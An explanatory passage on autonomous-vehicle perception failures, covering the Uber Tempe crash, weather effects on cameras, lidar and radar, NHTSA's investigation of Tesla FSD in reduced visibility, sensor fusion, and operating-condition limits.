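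The last safeguard was the operator, who looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and oversight. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars in autumn 2017 and rarely reviewed its recordings of those who remained.

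### An expected event that the software could not handle

Uber had reason to expect pedestrians to cross in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they regularly met such pedestrians, and their training included practice with dummies. The NTSB doesn't describe the images or lidar data Uber used to train the classifier, so nobody can tell from its report whether people pushing bicycles were rare or absent in that data. The labels may have been unstable because the object combined features of two known classes, but poor lidar data could also have caused this.

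The software had a label for unknown objects and used it 5.2 seconds before impact. An OOD score could have added little to this, since the harm came from the software then assuming that the unidentified object wouldn't move. A more cautious rule would have allowed for movement in any direction, or at least kept the object's earlier positions.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to consider that pedestrians might cross the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The changes could therefore have prevented this crash, but the developers already knew what the software would encounter.

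### How weather affects each sensor

Fog, rain, glare and darkness can cause driving software to fail even when every object on the road is familiar. These conditions affect sensors differently because a camera depends on light from elsewhere, while lidar and radar send out their own signals, and because the sensors use different wavelengths. Visible light and the near-infrared light of most lidars have wavelengths of about a thousandth of a millimetre or less, while automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres.

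| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Automotive radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | loses contrast with distance | loses signal on the way out and back, and receives echoes from the fog | loses very little |
| Glare | saturates, hiding part of the scene | may receive extra noise if it faces the sun | unaffected |
| Rain | loses contrast, and drops distort the view | receives echoes from drops and weaker ones from wet surfaces | loses some signal in heavy rain |
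| Darkness | depends on headlights and street lights | works normally | works normally |

Fog droplets are much larger than the wavelength of light, so they scatter it strongly, but they are hundreds of times smaller than the radar's wavelength. Raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength and affect the radar more.

Meteorologists define visibility V roughly as the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Over a distance d, the remaining share is

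exp(−3d/V).

If V is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image. A car that differs from the road by 40 brightness levels out of 255 in clear air differs by 9 levels at 50 metres in this fog, and by less than half a level at 150 metres. Lidar pulses must cross the fog twice, so only 5% of the usual signal returns from a car 50 metres away.

Training on foggy images can teach a network to recognise the car from 9 levels of contrast. This part of the problem is a covariate shift. At 150 metres, however, the information has almost disappeared, and more training can't restore it. The relation between inputs and labels also changes, because a blank patch of road usually means an empty road in a clear image but may hide a car in fog. Weighting the training data assumes that this relation stays the same, so relying on it here would create false confidence.

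Radar is robust, but its view is coarser. At 77 GHz, an antenna 10 centimetres wide has a beam of about 2.2°, which is 3.9 metres wide at 100 metres. Such a radar can measure the distance to an object well but may not show which lane the object is in.

The Tempe crash allows a limited comparison of radar, lidar and cameras at night. Radar detected the woman from about 107 metres and lidar from about 99 metres, but she first becomes visible on the camera recordings about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was 38 metres away. However, NTSB investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the video suggests, and a police officer driving the same car slowly at night could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres.

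### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* notes that Tesla requires drivers to be "fully attentive" while using it. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

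By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says the person killed was a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, dates the fatal crash to 28 November 2023.

Tesla began removing radar from its driving system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. The change included a "degradation detection system", meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. This is a form of OOD detection, aimed at unfamiliar conditions instead of new classes. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes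 in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A useful warning has to come much earlier. A driver who takes t seconds to respond, at speed v, and then brakes at a rate a needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a).

At 65 mph, with a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 133 metres to stop. The system must therefore warn the driver before the cameras' range falls below that distance. It has to estimate how far the cameras can see even when the road is empty, because an obstacle that appears and proves hard to identify may already be too close. This is harder than detecting an obvious fault such as a blocked lens.

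Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the loss of performance in glare. If the method reads the light sensor's output before ordinary image processing discards detail, it could help in bright scenes, but it couldn't recover parts of the image where the sensor had saturated or detail hidden by fog. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

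On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more crashes for review. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes this as a stage the regulator must complete before it can pursue a recall. Tesla did not immediately respond when Newsday (2026) asked for comment.

In a letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear by itself, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure adjustment with some bright lights. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the software can't recognise at all. It also requests material about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but the letter doesn't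 describe the document's contents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for Tesla to complete eight of them, including those on the nine crashes, photon-counting and the radar document. The answers about detection distances were still due in August. After another Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as an engineering analysis. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active or that poor visibility played a part.

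NHTSA has expressed concerns about a possible defect but has not yet concluded that one exists. Nine crashes are also little basis for comparing FSD with human drivers in fog or glare, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in those conditions. The true number of crashes may be higher, since NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data and labels could have led to under-reporting. The pattern within the crashes is stronger evidence, because a warning immediately before impact comes too late whatever the overall crash rate.

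### What a second type of sensor adds

Unlike Tesla, other developers of automated cars supplement cameras with radar or lidar. Newsday reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has dismissed lidar as unnecessary. Another sensor helps more if it doesn't fail at the same times as the camera.

Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and 91% in fog, and that 10% of obstacles appear in fog. It misses 10% overall. If a lidar has the same error rates and its errors are otherwise independent, the two together miss 8.3% of obstacles, little better than the camera alone. A radar that misses 10% in all weather is no more accurate on average than the lidar, but the camera and radar together miss only 1%. A test that reported only each sensor's average error would not show this difference.

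The car must also combine the sensors' outputs, a step called sensor fusion. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring the sensors to agree loses the radar's advantage in fog, because the camera detects nothing. A network can learn how much weight to give each sensor, but if its training data come from clear days, it will probably give the camera the most weight, which is harmful when the camera fails.

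In Tempe, Uber's software first detected the woman by radar, labelled her a vehicle and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software gave her a new label, treated her as a new object and could no longer determine her speed. It gave priority to certain sensors and to more recent detections. Radar measures speed best along its line of sight, so the first estimate might not have shown that she was walking across the road. Still, software that keeps a single track for each object can add later measurements to it, even if data from different sensors lead to different labels.

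Some failures affect every sensor. Mud or ice can cover them all, and a shared computer can discard a correct detection from any of them. The sensors can then agree on a wrong result, as the linked Patriot batteries apparently did.

### Limits on operating conditions

Developers can also limit a system to certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which they call its operational design domain. A system that isn't allowed to drive in snowstorms, for example, doesn't need to recognise every unfamiliar object in one.

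A limit can also tie speed to visibility. Suppose the sensors can detect obstacles up to 50 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road. The car can then stop in time from 52 mph if its software responds in half a second, but only from 32 mph if it depends on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds. A supervised system should therefore slow down earlier in fog than one that can handle the emergency itself.

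Uber's limits in Tempe allowed its cars to drive at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, but not on highways, in heavy rain or in snow. Uber did not restrict driving in the dark. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry road and a mapped route. A list of permitted conditions protects only against the hazards that the people writing it associate with those conditions. Uber's list allowed the cars onto a road where pedestrians crossed, although the cars' software couldn't reliably predict pedestrians' paths. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph.

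Limits also have to be enforced. Uber's software would not start outside a mapped route, but operators were responsible for observing the weather restrictions. Some conditions are easy to check automatically. A car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location, and predict where on the road the sun will shine into its cameras. Patches of fog and clouds of dust are harder because they may not appear on any map or forecast, so the car has to detect them with the same sensors that they impair.

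A car that detects it is reaching the limit of its permitted conditions still needs a safe way to stop driving. Uber's software sounded two alerts before the end of a mapped route, then slowed the car if the operator didn't take over. That works when the boundary is known in advance. But a car that enters a dust cloud at 65 mph travels 73 metres in the 2.5 seconds a driver takes to respond, so it would have to start slowing down before the driver takes over.
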